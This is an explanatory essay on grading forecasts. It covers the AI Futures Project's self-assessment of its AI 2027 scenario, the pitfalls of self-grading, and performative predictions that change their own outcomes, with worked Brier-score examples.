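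A reader could have guaranteed a correct answer by saying "between 0 and 100 per cent", but that range is useless. A common rule for scoring 90 per cent ranges therefore adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the range misses the answer. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. If the answer is 95, a range of 60 to 80 scores 20 + 20 × 15 = 320, while a range of 30 to 98 scores 68.

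### How the team behind *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* tells one detailed story instead of giving a probability for each event, so it has no Brier score. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth having even if a particular one was unlikely.

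The authors could still ask how fast the real world was moving through their story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which their research group published in February, compares the predictions for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. A pace of 100 per cent means progress exactly on schedule. These are the main comparisons:

| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
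|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, at its current rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A rising curve | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |
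| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | A rise during 2025 | About the level first assumed for the start of 2025 |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly on pace |

A late result can be scored as a percentage of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that the company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in two to three months, but it took about six. Lifland later estimated that valuations were rising at 44 per cent of the predicted pace.

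Coding tasks have two figures because the team published a graph with an error. Progress was slightly ahead of the curve the model should have produced but well behind the published one. A forecaster can fairly report both figures, but people relied on the published curve, so 66 per cent is the better grade.

The software test was a poor measure. AI covered only about a fifth of the predicted rise, but OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59 per cent of those, or about 82, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These made up 16 per cent of the test, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84 per cent, just short of the prediction.

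#### Where 65 per cent comes from

The team grouped its 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave figures between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the method. It summarised these as roughly 65 per cent. The 15 predictions averaged directly give 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent.

In an invented example, seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and eight others, two in each of four categories, are at 50 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging the predictions gives (7 × 100 + 8 × 50) ÷ 15 = 73 per cent, while averaging the five categories gives (100 + 4 × 50) ÷ 5 = 60 per cent. The results differ because the first method gives computing power more weight.

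The team preferred categories because it was less sure about what a given amount of computing power would achieve than about how much companies would buy. That is a good reason, and the choice gave the team a lower grade. If the team had published a grading rule with the scenario, readers would not have had to judge the reason.

The next step was to lengthen the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

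#### The later revisions

In August 2026 the same group raised its estimate, judging in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue had grown quickly, but the group had also changed its list of predictions. According to the update, it removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and left out one about China's largest AI company for lack of data. Removing the missed software test would tend to raise the grade, while removing computing predictions that had mostly come true would tend to lower it. The two percentages are therefore a poor measure of how much AI sped up between February and August.

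The worst miss in August was on a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI. AI seemed much more prominent to the authors than it had a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but forecasters rarely question a measure on which they did well. They were more direct about the scenario's account of mid-2026, which they called "more of a miss", partly because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one.

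### Whether AI's effect on AI research should count for more

A critic argued on the blog Second Thoughts that the 65 per cent figure gave too little weight to the most important prediction, that AI would speed up AI research. The second half of the story depends on this speed-up, which the AI Futures Project had put at only 17 per cent. Benchmark scores and data centres matter much less to whether AI can improve itself.

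Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the 17 per cent was misleading. In April 2025 his team had overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers, because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. That help had since grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point.

To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario began with AI making research 1.3 times as fast and predicted 1.6 times by the following February. The team later decides that the starting figure was really 1.05 and that the February figure is 1.35. AI's contribution has risen by 0.3, as predicted, but if we measure from the original 1.3, it has risen by only 0.05, or 17 per cent of the predicted rise.

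Lifland described the figure differently, as a pace "17% slower than we predicted", which would mean 83 per cent of the predicted pace. This looks like a slip, since he also said the team compared its latest estimate with the unrevised one from April 2025, which fits Kokotajlo's explanation. The critic corrected the post after hearing from both.

The critic was right that this measure should carry more weight than seven figures for computing power for anyone who wants to know whether AI will soon transform AI research. But it also has the weakest data. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and much of the evidence is researchers' estimates of their own gains, which have been unreliable.

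By November 2026 the same measure had gone from the worst grade to the best. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74), which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

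Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. A 4 per cent forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.92. One such miss could be bad luck, but the team took it as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the cause. METR also said it would not be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3, and a figure of 1.3 would leave little to explain.

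Forecasts that change this much should have wide ranges. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. By August it had moved to November 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change to November 2027, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting.

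### What self-grading can hide

The AI Futures Project published its calculations, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic. The written predictions are harder to check. The team judged most of them to be on pace, but some were easy to get right. The team admitted that its description of how companies train models to follow a written set of principles was already true in April 2025. Other predictions were vague, such as the scenario's claim that companies would update their models "frequently", which a reader pointed out could mean daily or every few months.

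The grader can also interpret evidence generously. The team called its prediction about help with biological weapons "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to stricter safety levels. One reader objected that Anthropic had acted as a precaution, saying only that it could not rule out the need for the stricter level. Another noted that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether a model truly shares its makers' aims.

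A forecaster's friends may judge a forecast even more generously. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says of a forecast Kokotajlo made in 2021, "He got it all right". Alexander immediately takes this back and lists misses, including American limits on chip exports to China, which the forecast expected in mid-2024 but which came in late 2022. Many readers will remember the praise better than the list of misses.

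Outsiders can be lenient too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in September 2025 that progress was "roughly one month behind" and called the early predictions substantially vindicated. But those predictions covered only about four months. If four months of predicted progress takes five months, the pace is 80 per cent of the forecast, and at that pace a two-year forecast would be fulfilled six months late.

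The best protection is for someone else to grade the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) comes close. It grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

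### Forecasts that change what they predict

All of this scoring assumes that the forecast did not influence the result. But if people believe a forecast, their belief can make the predicted outcome more or less likely.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the rate to about every two years. By the 1990s the industry was publishing shared roadmaps based on this rate, so that chip makers and their suppliers could have each new generation ready at the same time. A company that planned for slower progress expected its rivals to overtake it. The prediction had become a target, so its later accuracy was partly a result of the industry's coordination. The pace still slowed in the 2010s, although companies spent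 heavily to keep it up.

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst damage did not happen. Anyone who scored the warning by the state of the ozone layer today would wrongly mark it as a failure.

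In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave the name "performative prediction" to predictions that influence their own outcomes. A small model shows the difficulty. Suppose that without any warning a harm has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and that a more alarming forecast makes people take more precautions. If a forecaster announces probability *p*, the true probability becomes:

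0.6 − 0.5*p*

| Announced probability | True probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% |

If announcing a probability *p* makes the true probability of the harm 0.6 − 0.5*p*, the only self-consistent forecast is 40 per cent, the solution to *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who ignores people's reaction will announce 60 per cent, and the harm will happen half as often as she said. If she keeps correcting herself in public, her forecasts will go from 60 to 30 to 45 to 37.5 per cent and eventually settle at 40. With a stronger reaction, they might never settle. If the true probability were 1 − 1.5*p*, the self-consistent forecast would still be 40 per cent, but a forecaster who began at 50 would move to 25, then 62.5, then about 6.

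Herbert Simon studied this problem in the 1950s. He showed that a pollster can publish an accurate election forecast even if voters react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote. But the pollster still has to know how voters will react in order to find that forecast.

Accuracy can also conflict with preventing a serious harm. In the table, the accurate forecast leaves a 40 per cent chance of harm, while an exaggerated forecast of 80 per cent cuts that chance to 20 per cent. A forecaster who wants to prevent the harm has a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop listening.

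Scoring can make things worse when a forecast tends to fulfil itself. Suppose that announcing a probability *p* that a bank will fail makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*, because some savers withdraw their money when they hear the forecast. An honest forecaster would announce 50 per cent, which would still be accurate after the announcement, and expect a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who announced certain failure would make it 90 per cent likely and expect a better score of 0.10, so the scoring rewards her for making the bank more likely to fail.

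A forecast about AI can help bring about what it predicts or help prevent it. An investor who believes that AI will soon do most office work may pay for the data centres that make it possible, and an accountancy firm with the same belief may stop hiring trainees before the software is ready. The November update to *AI 2027*, by contrast, urges companies to pause or slow down, so its authors hope that their forecast will change the outcome. They made the forecast conditional on there being no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Until August, their published explanations implied that they had allowed for political delays, although some of them were assuming none.

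The condition is sensible, but it needs a threshold. If the leading companies pause for six weeks in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecasters could say the slowdown voided their forecast, while critics could say six weeks made no difference.

### When "the warning worked" becomes an excuse

A forecaster might give each of ten disasters a 90 per cent chance. If none of them happens, his average Brier score is 0.81, but he can reject that score by saying that people listened to him every time. Any law, speech or committee might count as the response that prevented a disaster, so no outcome can show that his forecasts were wrong.

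The excuse that a warning prevented the harm it predicted is sometimes true, and evidence about the steps between the warning and the outcome helps to show it. In the ozone case, scientists could measure the fall in production of the gases and then the fall in the amount in the air. The case of the "millennium bug" is less clear. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers warned that they would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But little also went wrong in countries that had spent much less, such as Italy. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old software and used products that engineers elsewhere had already fixed. If someone had written down in 1997 how many failures to expect in a country that did nothing, the two sides would have had less to argue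 about.

A forecaster can do this by naming the response in advance and giving one probability with it and another without it. Suppose an economist gives a 60 per cent chance that large accountancy firms will halve their intake of trainees by 2030. She thinks the chance would fall to 35 per cent if, by September 2028, the government were paying half the wages of at least 10,000 trainees. Her Brier score then depends on what the government does as well as what the firms do:

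| | Intake halved | Intake not halved |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays the wages (forecast 35%) | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Government does not (forecast 60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If ministers only publish a strategy, or pay for 2,000 trainees, she is scored on her forecast of 60 per cent and can't say later that her warning worked. She also has no reason to exaggerate, because ministers can already see what they would gain by acting from the gap between 60 and 35 per cent.

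The response needs to be defined as exactly as the harm. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for revising government plans that could serve as examples, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. The second trigger would still need an agreed way to measure the share of research that AI has automated.

Even a perfect forecaster should claim only part of the credit. Suppose the government pays the wages and the intake does not halve. By the economist's own figures, that result had a 65 per cent chance with the payments and a 40 per cent chance without them. If the payments never cause a firm to cut its intake, they made the difference in 25 of every 65 such cases, or 38 per cent, and in the other 40 the intake would not have halved even without them.

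A series of such forecasts would be more convincing. Suppose the economist makes 20 warnings with the same two probabilities, and governments respond as she specified to 12 of them. If the harm follows in four of those 12 cases and in five of the other eight, the rates are 33 and 63 per cent, close to the probabilities she gave. As with the question about AI tutors, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the responses, but her critics would have had a fair chance to show that she was wrong.
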